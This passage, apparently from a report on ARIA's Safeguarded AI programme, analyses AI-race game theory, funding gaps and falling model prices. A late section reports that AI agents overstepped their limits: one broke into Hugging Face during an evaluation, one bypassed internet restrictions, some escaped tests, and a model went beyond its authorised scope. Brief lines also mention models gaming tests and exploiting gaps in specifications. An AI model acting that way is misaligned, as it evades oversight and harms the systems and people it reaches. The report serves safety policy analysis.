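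*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* handles this better by giving a world in which nobody builds superhuman AI its own value, between those of winning and doom. The worse doom is relative to the gains from winning, the lower the probability of doom needed to make cooperation rational. A probability of 10 per cent is enough if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

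The nine-to-one valuation changes Dalrymple's game by making an ordinary year without advanced AI worth 0.9 instead of 0. With a 10-year restriction, α is then about 96 per cent even if safe AI earns nothing, and an accident risk of just over 5 per cent produces a Stag Hunt. At a 10 per cent risk, a player who cares only about profit needs safe AI to earn more than three-quarters of mainstream value, while one who cares about survival doesn't need it to earn anything.

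The answer therefore depends on who makes the decision, which Dalrymple leaves open. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that governments decide. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. They leave out the tactics of individual firms and assume that a country can always speed up by diverting resources from risk reduction. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of advanced AI exceed the advantage of being first, though countries may still choose to race.

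They also acknowledge that there are several overlapping races, among states, firms and researchers, with different incentives in each. Private companies currently build most AI, and the less favourable numbers apply to them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes an earlier model in which firms learn by watching one another. Without policy incentives, firms in the model often ignored safety norms in the hope of getting ahead. A government could change this by making firms liable for accidents or by restricting mainstream AI, but the incentive would then come from the law, whereas Dalrymple wanted it to come from safe AI's earnings.

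### Trust among more than two players

Cooperation is possible in a Stag Hunt but not necessarily likely. In the hopeful case, a player gains 0.15 by choosing safe design if the other player does too, but loses about 0.19 by choosing it if the other takes the mainstream approach. Safe design therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the player is at least 57 per cent sure that the other will also choose it.

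The confidence a player needs in the other rises quickly near the border with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the 13-year case, which describes what people would *believe* after a successful programme, mutual safety is worth 0.53 and desertion 0.50. Because the gain is so small, a player would have to be 87 per cent sure that the other would also give up the race. With a 14-year restriction and an α0 of 5 per cent, roughly the official target, the required confidence is 98 per cent. This is a strong reason to want safe AI to earn much more than the target, even when a lower figure is sufficient in the model.

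Each additional player raises the confidence required in every rival if a single defection is enough to start the race. With five rivals who decide independently, the required confidence in each rises from 57 to 89 per cent, or from 87 to 97 per cent. International agreement could provide some of that confidence, although by May 2026 Ammann thought timely consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

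Some models are less sensitive to the number of competitors. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that its main results hold for two or several competitors, and that the time-scale of the race matters more. In a long race, social welfare sometimes improves when regulators encourage risk-taking instead of compliance with safety rules. Players may also have more options than Dalrymple allows. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in his opening model, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

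### Leaders and followers

Dalrymple's players start level, and one who chooses safe design when the other doesn't has only a 5 per cent chance of winning. A developer that is years ahead could do much better. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that a leader with a large enough advantage can take as much care as society would want and still win. A large enough lead also favours safety in ARIA's game. In the hopeful case, if the safe player's chance of beating a mainstream rival rises above about 37 per cent, safe design becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

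But a lead also makes an unrestricted race more attractive to the leader. A player who would win it 80 per cent of the time can expect 0.41 from the race instead of 0.28, and will refuse any agreement unless α is above about 41 per cent. The follower would accept a much lower α. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* cites a model in which better information about the competitors' positions can raise the overall risk of disaster.

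### A rival that keeps improving

The formula holds mainstream AI's yearly value constant. If that value grows, the game oddly becomes more favourable to safe design. At 3 per cent annual growth, the years after a 10-year restriction account for 80 per cent of the total value instead of 59.5 per cent, and the safe players are due to receive all the value from those years.

This assumes that they can return to full value as soon as the restriction ends. Ten years of restraint might instead leave them with less experience, fewer customers and weaker research teams than a rival who never stopped. They would have to recover at least 73 per cent of the later value in the hopeful case, and 93 per cent in the 13-year case, to keep the Stag Hunt from turning back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A permanent shortfall of 7 per cent could therefore do more damage than ten years without earnings.

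The players also choose only once, at the start. Real developers can reconsider every year, so *Who's Driving?* (2025) treats the race as a dynamic game between dissimilar competitors with imperfect information. Staying in the agreement should become easier as the end of the restriction approaches. Five years into the hopeful case, α for the remaining five years has risen to 81 per cent, and a mainstream accident risk of 20 per cent is enough to keep a safe player from leaving. But mainstream developers also work on safety during those five years. If their training, testing and monitoring lead people to believe that the risk has fallen from 50 to, say, 15 per cent, leaving becomes rational again, however well the guaranteed systems have performed.

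## ARIA's £59 million programme beside frontier AI spending

In his game, Dalrymple assumes that somebody can build guaranteed-safe AI worth adopting. ARIA gave him £59 million to try to build it. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027, but it has changed a good deal. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled an £18 million award, almost a third of the budget, because frontier models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected.

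### The design of 2024

The original programme had three technical areas, called scaffolding, machine learning and applications.

Scaffolding meant the mathematics and software for writing down guarantees. ARIA funded 22 theory projects and wanted them to jointly produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages that people, and later AI systems, would use to write world models, specifications and proof certificates. Other teams would build the platform that stores and checks these, and the interface for experts to use it. ARIA also sought economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how the public could govern the resulting systems.

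The machine-learning team would then turn frontier AI into a general method for producing verified systems. ARIA imagined containing the frontier AI in a secure facility and releasing only its products to customers, as narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. One non-profit organisation was to receive the whole £18 million. ARIA expected it to be based in the UK, attract world-class machine-learning staff, and have a diverse board that would hold it to its mission. Bengio, the programme's Scientific Director, would support it. ARIA (2025) first offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The deadline for the £18 million was 1 October 2025.

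Application teams were meanwhile looking for customers. In one of two projects led from the University of Oxford (2025), Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker planned to use PRISM, a set of tools for analysing probabilistic models, to give quantitative guarantees for AI that runs business processes. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then modelled the processes they described and picked the most promising uses. ARIA planned a second round of funding to turn some of this work into products, built with the gatekeeper that the machine-learning team was supposed to supply.

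### Two reasons for changing course

Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the non-profit METR showed the same trend. He now thought many of the capabilities he had wanted to pay for would arrive soon "by default". He told colleagues he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

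According to HASH, the team would have used the money to fine-tune frontier models (train them further) to behave in ways that suited verification. The planners had thought nobody could use the mathematical toolkit without this extra training, but by 2026 they no longer thought so.

The decision looks sensible. A new organisation would have needed months to hire people and secure a building, with about two years left before the programme ended. Any model it fine-tuned would have competed with newer general models that ARIA's other teams could rent. Still, Dalrymple was relying on a forecast that the missing capabilities would come, and nobody had yet shown that an ordinary frontier model could do everything the £18 million team was meant to do.

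By May 2026 Ammann had taken over as Programme Director and Dalrymple had become Technical Advisor. In the new thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million into the tools and gave a second reason for the change of plan. The plan in the first thesis was to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient instead.

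ARIA had made a related admission when it dropped the second round of applications. That round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of selling AI, in which customers get a verified product but no access to the general model behind it. This would reduce the danger only if the general model stayed restricted, because selling grid operators a safer product does little to contain a dangerous capability that anyone can buy directly. ARIA said the speed of progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use AI can serve both peaceful and harmful ends).

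The two reasons have opposite implications for whether bounded systems can compete. Faster progress makes their proofs cheaper to produce, while the lack of agreement keeps less constrained rivals on the market. The new plan therefore funds work that is useful whatever everyone else does. In the game, a safe player did very badly against a mainstream one, but a water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected even if no AI developer accepts a limit.

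But the change also meant that ARIA stopped work on two of Dalrymple's three planned demonstrations before either produced a result. These were a controller that beats uncertified rivals and a system in real production. The trial of guaranteed-safe AI never took place, so it can't be counted as a failure. The change does show that a specialised team with £18 million, or at least its funder, did not expect the team to stay ahead of general models for long.

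### From power grids to firewalls

ARIA committed £20 million to its new interest in cybersecurity. In its call for proposals of 20 May 2026, it offered three to six "Blue Teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. One independent "Red Team" would receive £2–3 million to attack that software. In each eight-week cycle, a Blue Team spends six weeks building and proving a component, the Red Team spends one week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the attack and choosing the next target.

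Dalrymple's favourite example in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals along dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet. He chose information technology partly because results come sooner there and because he wanted tools people could use to oversee AI systems that do long research tasks. He also had a precedent in HACMS, an earlier programme at the US defence research agency DARPA that built verified software for vehicles, including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

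By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It did not announce the amounts. At the lowest rates in the call, seven Blue Teams and a Red Team would cost £19.5 million, nearly the whole fund. But ARIA kept inviting applications, so it has probably made some smaller awards or found more money.

The open call takes applications in quarterly batches. The first ran from 4 September to 31 October 2026, and ARIA promised applicants an answer on 30 November. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in a given quarter. In late November, ARIA's *Funding* still listed the call as open.

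ARIA defends the choice of cybersecurity by estimating that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The estimate is based on a European Commission figure of £5 trillion for the worldwide cost of cybercrime in 2020. ARIA says about 30 to 40 per cent of such losses, which would be £1.5–2 trillion, come from attacks on the software itself rather than from tricks such as phishing.

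This overstates what verified software could earn. Attackers who can't get in through the code will try phishing more often, so some of the losses would shift to phishing. And a firm that hardens a free operating system protects millions of people who never pay it. ARIA calls the benefit a public good, which is a fair argument for spending public money but also a reason private investors might hold back.

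### Comparing the budgets

The most obvious comparison, with big technology companies' capital spending, is also the least fair. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend a combined $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon later raised its own plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). ARIA's £59 million is about $80 million at $1.35 to the pound, which is roughly what the four companies would spend every hour under the $725 billion plan.

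ARIA's £59 million is spread over three and a half years, averaging about £17 million, or $23 million, a year. Annual frontier AI spending is about 32,000 times that.

The gap is smaller when similar kinds of spending are compared, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. The companies' capital spending pays for buildings, power equipment and chips, which last for years and are used for searches, shopping and other firms' ordinary software as well as frontier AI. ARIA, which has no data centre to build and would have little use for one, mostly pays for researchers and their computing time.

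A funding round is a closer match for a research programme, since both are fixed sums spent over several years. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). That is nearly 380 times ARIA's budget. Most of it may go on serving customers and renting computers, but if OpenAI spent only a tenth on research, that would still be almost 38 times ARIA's budget.

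Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026), citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic had passed that level by the end of July. A run rate projects recent sales over a year, so it can be well above what the company received in the past twelve months. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). If Anthropic kept up its reported rate for a year and spent 1 per cent of that revenue on guarantees, it would spend $650 million, about eight times the budget of the whole ARIA programme.

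The gap between ARIA's programme and frontier AI spending is enormous, and frontier companies could outspend ARIA in its own field if they chose to. Google DeepMind has made a small start in that field. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, describes four weeks of work with an AI proof system on the encryption behind the messaging service Signal. DeepMind charged nothing and did not disclose the cost. It has not said whether it will turn this work into a business.

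### Safe AI and correct software

Other funders work in areas close to ARIA's, but they pay for different things. Projects on safe AI try to control what an AI system does, while projects on correct software try to make a program meet its specification, whether or not the program involves AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds safe AI through its Alignment Project. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that £27 million is available for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. The backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA itself, so adding the whole £27 million to ARIA's budget would count some of the money twice. The project supports methods for keeping advanced AI from behaving in unintended ways, with or without a proof. Most of the money may well improve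 the training and monitoring of unconstrained frontier models, which would make them harder for guaranteed systems to beat.

ARIA's related £49.8 million programme, Scaling Trust, funds tools that let AI agents deal securely with each other when neither side trusts the other. ARIA wants part of the research to provide provable guarantees where security has only held up in tests. An agent that negotiates a contract within proved limits would be a bounded system, so Scaling Trust is now arguably closer to the original aim of Safeguarded AI than the firewall work is.

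DARPA's recent money has gone to software. Its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest, asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source programs, but did not require proofs. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that each of seven finalists received $2 million, and that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave over $1 million in credits for their models. The three winning teams then shared $8.5 million, according to CyberScoop.

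| Programme | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m, mid-2024 to end of 2027 | At first AI with guarantees, now mainly tools for proof and verified software |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | £49.8m | Secure dealings between AI agents, some of them with proofs |
| AISI, Alignment Project | £27m for some 60 projects | Safe AI, with or without guarantees |
| DARPA, AI Cyber Challenge | $14m to finalists and $8.5m in final prizes | AI that finds and repairs software flaws |

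The approach in the DARPA contest competes with ARIA's. A company worried about attacks can pay for proofs, or it can have an AI search its code for flaws and repair them. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that defenders who rely on repair must keep racing attackers. Better AI helps both sides find flaws about equally, but defenders must also install each repair on old systems that can't easily be switched off, and attackers can use the delay. This argument is good where installing a repair takes months, but weaker for a web service whose owner can update it within the hour. For such services, search and repair will probably win because it is cheaper.

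Private investors also tend to fund work on correct mathematics and code. Start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom develop AI that writes machine-checked mathematical proofs. A better proof-writer would not by itself limit an AI agent, but it would make the certificate for a grid controller easier to find. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, has a purpose closer to that of guaranteed-safe AI. It aims to build an AI without goals of its own that can estimate whether another system's proposed action would cause harm. Such an estimate could be used to block dangerous actions, but it would not be a guarantee unless somebody could prove a bound on its errors.

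Verifying ordinary software and proving limits on AI can overlap, as they do in ARIA's project on containing AI agents. A "sandbox" is a closed environment that stops a program from reaching the rest of a computer or the internet. If engineers prove that a sandbox has no way out through its code, they have both verified ordinary software and set a proven limit on the AI inside. The limit doesn't cover whether the agent's advice is good or what people do with it. But engineers can specify it without modelling the whole world, which makes the project one of the more promising on ARIA's list.

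### People

A shortage of talent might limit guaranteed-safe AI even if money didn't. ARIA expects each cybersecurity team to have two to four people. The seL4 operating-system kernel, ARIA's example of how much labour proofs used to take, required about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. A team of three has 18 person-weeks of building time in each cycle, and at seL4's pace it could verify about 120 lines in that time. ARIA is relying on AI to do nearly all of the work that proof engineers used to do.

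ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. A project that lasts the full fifteen months has room for eight cycles, so computing could take £1.6 million of a £3 million award. That would leave £1.4 million for three people over fifteen months, or about £370,000 per person per year including overheads. That should be enough to pay experienced engineers well in Britain.

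ARIA's funding is unlikely to be enough to outbid a frontier laboratory for someone it badly wants, because laboratories can also offer shares. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, and the funding round it sought in September would raise that to about $1.4 trillion. At that price, shares that tracked the company's valuation would have gained 64 per cent in half a year. A public agency cannot offer anything similar, but a team that plans to start its own company might. ARIA encourages such companies and offers to introduce teams to investors.

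Competition to hire machine-learning engineers is the fiercest, and the cancelled £18 million organisation would have needed many of them. ARIA's teams avoid most of this competition by renting models. ARIA instead looks for teams that combine deep expertise in security, formal methods and AI-assisted work. It runs a matching service for applicants who lack one of these, which suggests that few existing groups have all three.

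The theory projects give some idea of which researchers are available. In August 2026, 15 of the 22 were active and seven were closed. Universities host 16, and the rest belong to independent researchers, small companies and research organisations. Two are at Tallinn University of Technology and one is at the University of Pisa, so ARIA has looked beyond Britain. Several concern category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. These researchers are well suited to designing a language for world models, but few are likely to have spent their careers securing firewalls against professional attackers.

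The same names also recur. Yoshida led a theory project and the one on business processes. HASH works on both the supply-chain application and the tools for people and AI to write models together. Bengio has been Scientific Director of Safeguarded AI, advises the Alignment Project and founded LawZero. This is weak evidence of a shortage, since successful applicants to one scheme often apply to another, but it fits Ammann's description of formal methods as "a specialist's instrument".

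Better AI should ease the shortage of people who can write proofs sooner than the shortage of people who can write specifications. HASH had to interview more than 80 professionals to learn which supply-chain problems were worth modelling. An AI could have arranged those interviews and drafted the model afterwards, but someone who knows how a drug gets from factory to pharmacy would still have had to spot what the draft left out, and people with that knowledge already have other jobs.

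### What the gap proves

The budget gap would be decisive if guaranteed-safe AI required separately trained frontier models. No programme of ARIA's size could train one and keep replacing it, and Dalrymple gave up even the more modest plan of fine-tuning other companies' models. The £18 million decision is strong evidence that funding determines whether a developer that has to train its own models can compete.

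For £200,000 every eight weeks, a team that rents its models can use systems that cost others billions to develop. Ammann told applicants to use whatever AI and tools they could get. For these teams, the relevant comparison is between the cost of specifying, proving and maintaining one product and its value to buyers. ARIA looks for uses worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once they are mature. One success on that scale would repay the programme, regardless of how much Amazon spent on data centres.

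Rivals can rent the same models, and programmers who skip the proof also work faster with AI. Ammann concedes that the ability to verify software has lagged behind the ability to write it. Whether this leaves verified products better or worse off depends on how one measures the safety tax.

Suppose a component costs £100,000 to write and another £1 million to prove correct. AI then makes writing ten times cheaper and proving only five times cheaper, so the costs fall to £10,000 and £200,000. The verified component used to cost 11 times as much as the unverified one and now costs 21 times as much, so it has fallen further behind on relative cost. But a buyer who expects flaws in the component to cost £500,000, and thinks the proof would prevent them, would have refused to pay £1 million for the proof and should now pay £200,000 for it.

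The market for proofs can therefore grow even as unverified software's price advantage widens. Growth is most likely for widely used components that seldom change, because each proof protects more users for longer, and least likely for software that its owners rewrite every week.

Relying on rented models is risky because a supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a model, or refuse the security work that Blue and Red Teams need to do. A badly behaved model could also cause harm that a proof checker wouldn't catch, for instance by suggesting a specification with a gap it could exploit. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions. She writes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and ARIA wants to know whether it can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

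ARIA also hopes to influence how the frontier companies spend their much larger budgets. Its toolkit will be open source, and Dalrymple expects those companies to train their models on it because they are eager for difficult new tasks. Writing code with a proof is a good training task because the proof has to cover every input, whereas a model can learn to cheat on a set of tests, for example by writing a program that works only on the tested inputs. If the companies take this up, each new model will be better at using ARIA's tools, at the companies' own expense. DeepMind's work on Signal shows that at least one of them is interested in proving software correct. It is much less clear that any of them wants to sell its best model only from behind a gatekeeper, as ARIA originally hoped.

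## The falling price and rising ability of general-purpose models

A bounded system takes time to build, and its developers can tolerate less delay if general-purpose models are quickly getting better and cheaper. Published estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls range from a factor of less than two per year to a factor of several hundred, depending on the method.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

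Developers charge for their models by the token, a word or part of a word, and usually quote a price per million tokens. An average of these prices would miss most of the improvement, because new models tend to cost about as much as the models they surpass. Researchers therefore track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. On one of them, a set of PhD-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33 per cent when it came out in March 2023, and it cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 a much smaller model, Phi 4, scored 53 per cent at 12 cents per million tokens. The price of GPT-4's score had fallen more than 300-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch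 instead fits a line through the models that were cheapest at each point in that period, which gives 40-fold a year. Its results for other scores and benchmarks range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though the steepest falls came in the last year of its data and may not continue.

Token prices don't fully measure cost because models use different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. "Reasoning" models write out long workings before answering, so their answers can be expensive even when their token prices are low. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied each model's token use by its token price to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They attribute the difference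 from Epoch's figures partly to the extra tokens and partly to their data starting after the technology's first years.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch also measured the cost of whole answers in *The plunging price of thought* (2026). They found that the cost of achieving a given score had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 81 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents per question.

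The price of a given level of ability falls fastest when that level is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the fall averages 66 per cent in the first quarter and slows to 32 per cent a quarter after two years, equivalent to roughly 75-fold and 5-fold declines a year. One possible reason, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

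Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline by estimating how price depends on ability across all the models on sale, instead of following only the cheapest. At constant ability, the price per token fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 10 to 59 per cent. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and there was no further fall from January to July 2026. Customers who stayed with the same model gained little, because the prices of existing models fell only 7 per cent a year.

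| What the estimate prices | Researchers | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token from the cheapest model with a given score | Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Running a benchmark at a given score | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Answering one question at a given score | Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
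| A token at constant ability, across the market | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives another low estimate, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap between Zhu's and Epoch's estimates. When Zhu follows the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price per token still falls by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the periods studied and the number of tokens used. Emberson and Roodman let the buyer choose the cheapest reasoning setting as well as the cheapest model, and a strong new model may need very few tokens to match an old score.

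Zhu's first version estimated the price per completed task, but the revised paper withdraws the estimate. It relied on token counts measured only once, in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month. The data are compatible with a rise or a fall in that price, so they neither support nor contradict Epoch's 13-fold figure.

The relevant rate for a bounded system depends on how often its customers would otherwise switch models. A company that sorts customer emails can switch to a cheaper model every quarter and get close to Epoch's rate. A grid operator is unlikely to switch so often, so its savings may be closer to Zhu's rate.

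### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. In an example from IMD, a Swiss business school, the price of a unit of AI work falls from a dollar to 10 cents, but the job grows from one unit to 50, so the bill rises from one dollar to five. Something like this happened at Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers began using an AI coding tool.

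The models that score highest on benchmarks have also become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as older levels of performance became cheaper. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A bounded system may therefore cost less to run than the best general model available at the time, but far more than a general model that performs equally well.

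Time per task can fall even as ability rises. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

### How quickly ability rises

METR measures a model's ability by its "50 per cent time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, but METR considers longer estimates unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and roughly every four months more recently, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*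 (2026).

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In a data insight that month, Epoch reported that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*, so newer scores may not be comparable with these.

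No model stays in front for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Four days later it shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 53 points each. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and within a week it led that index with 58. By mid-November Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch's index. Such short leads are a hazard for frontier developers too. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that they have little time to profit from a lead and may struggle to keep customers.

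Gundlach and colleagues cite a lag of a few months to a year for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On GPQA Diamond in November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and middling prices were open, while the highest-scoring models were closed.

This competition also affects the prices of closed models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced on 30 July that GPT-5.6 Luna would cost 80 per cent less and Terra, a mid-range model, 20 per cent less. OpenAI attributed the cuts to more efficient systems. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on the company, and that three weeks after launch is unusually early for a price cut. Zhu's main index ends in July, so the flat prices of early 2026 may not have lasted.

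Open-weight models show that a product can lag the frontier by months and still win customers with some other advantage. This is encouraging for developers of bounded systems, but the advantage of open-weight models is usually price, and a safety proof makes a system more expensive.

### A bounded system that takes three years

Suppose a company starts building a verified grid controller at the end of 2026 and finishes at the end of 2029. At launch, it does its job as well as the best general model of 2026 could have, at the same running cost, say $1 per order. Meanwhile, general models follow either a slow or a fast published trend.

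| General models at the end of 2029 | Slow trend | Fast trend |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the ability that cost $1 in 2026 | 22 cents (Zhu's 40 per cent a year) | 0.05 cents (Epoch's 13-fold a year) |
| Task length at 50 per cent success, from 16 hours in 2026 | 3.5 working months (doubling every 7 months) | 4 working years (doubling every 4 months) |

The controller would cost almost 5 times as much as an equally able general model on the slow trend, and about 2,200 times as much on the fast one. If the fast decline slowed with age as Emberson and Roodman found, the ratio would still be about 1,600. On Epoch's index, the best general model would be 42 points ahead, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Three-year extrapolations of such steep trends are very uncertain, particularly for task length, which METR can no longer measure properly.

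The price ratios matter little on a grid, however bad they look. A controller that sends an order every five seconds sends 6.3 million a year, which would cost $6.3 million at $1 each. Switching to the general model would save about $4.9 million a year on the slow trend and nearly the whole $6.3 million on the fast one. Balancing Britain's grid costs billions of pounds a year, so either saving is well under 1 per cent of the total, and once the general model is cheap, further price cuts hardly change the buyer's decision.

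A gap in ability could matter much more. Even if the balancing bill were only £3 billion a year, a newer model that cut it by 1 per cent would save £30 million, about six times the controller's running cost. The operator would then have to decide whether the guarantee was worth more than that saving. But a model at the 2026 level may already be close to the best possible at grid control, in which case another 42 points on a general index would bring the operator nothing. The three-year delay would harm a bounded programming assistant far more, because its users can always find a use for more ability.

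If the controller is a wrapper, however, the proof covers only the gatekeeper and the backup, so the company can put in the best model of 2029 on launch day without a new proof. It should still test how often the gatekeeper rejects that model's commands.

Suppose each check costs 10 cents and the gatekeeper is wrapped around a general model as capable as the 2026 one. On the slow trend, an order costs 22 cents without the gatekeeper and 32 cents with it. On the fast trend, it costs 0.05 cents without the gatekeeper and just over 10 cents with it, or about 200 times as much. Either way, the gatekeeper adds 10 cents per order, or about $630,000 a year for the grid. A business that earns a fraction of a cent per answer could not afford the extra 10 cents.

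A controller whose proof covers the neural network itself, and has to be partly redone for each new model, falls between these two cases. If redoing the proof takes six months, the controller will always be about half a year behind, or 7 points on Epoch's index. That is within the range of the open-weight models' lag, and a buyer who wants a guarantee would probably accept it. The time needed to repeat a proof may therefore matter more than the time needed for the first one. The company could also build on an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw, but the open-weight lag would then be added to its own.

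### What frontier developers paid for safety in 2026

General-purpose developers also lost time to safety problems. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

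A broader pause followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company was halting all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Safety problems also reduced what OpenAI could sell. It offered the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra only to a small group of testers. It then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, a Reuters report based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

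Safety problems delay unconstrained models too, and any comparison that ignores this is wrong, but these delays are small beside a three-year delay. At 14 points a year, stopping all progress for two weeks would set a developer back about half a point on Epoch's index. Epoch AI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the shelved release may have set OpenAI back by only a few weeks. OpenAI could also keep selling its older models, whereas a company building its first bounded system has nothing to sell until that system is finished.

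The pauses do suggest that frontier developers might themselves buy bounded systems. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported fault was that it went beyond what its users had authorised, and a gatekeeper is meant to block that kind of behaviour. A proved sandbox might have contained some of the agents that escaped from tests. If such a tool brought a flagship release forward by even a month, it could easily repay the cost of the proof. The developer would still have to specify what counts as authorised, which is much easier for network connections than for everything an office assistant might do.

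### High scores and reliability

A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail more often than any grid operator could accept. A model that answers 81 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly gets almost one in five wrong, and METR, in its headline measure, counts a task as within a model's ability even if the model fails at it half the time.

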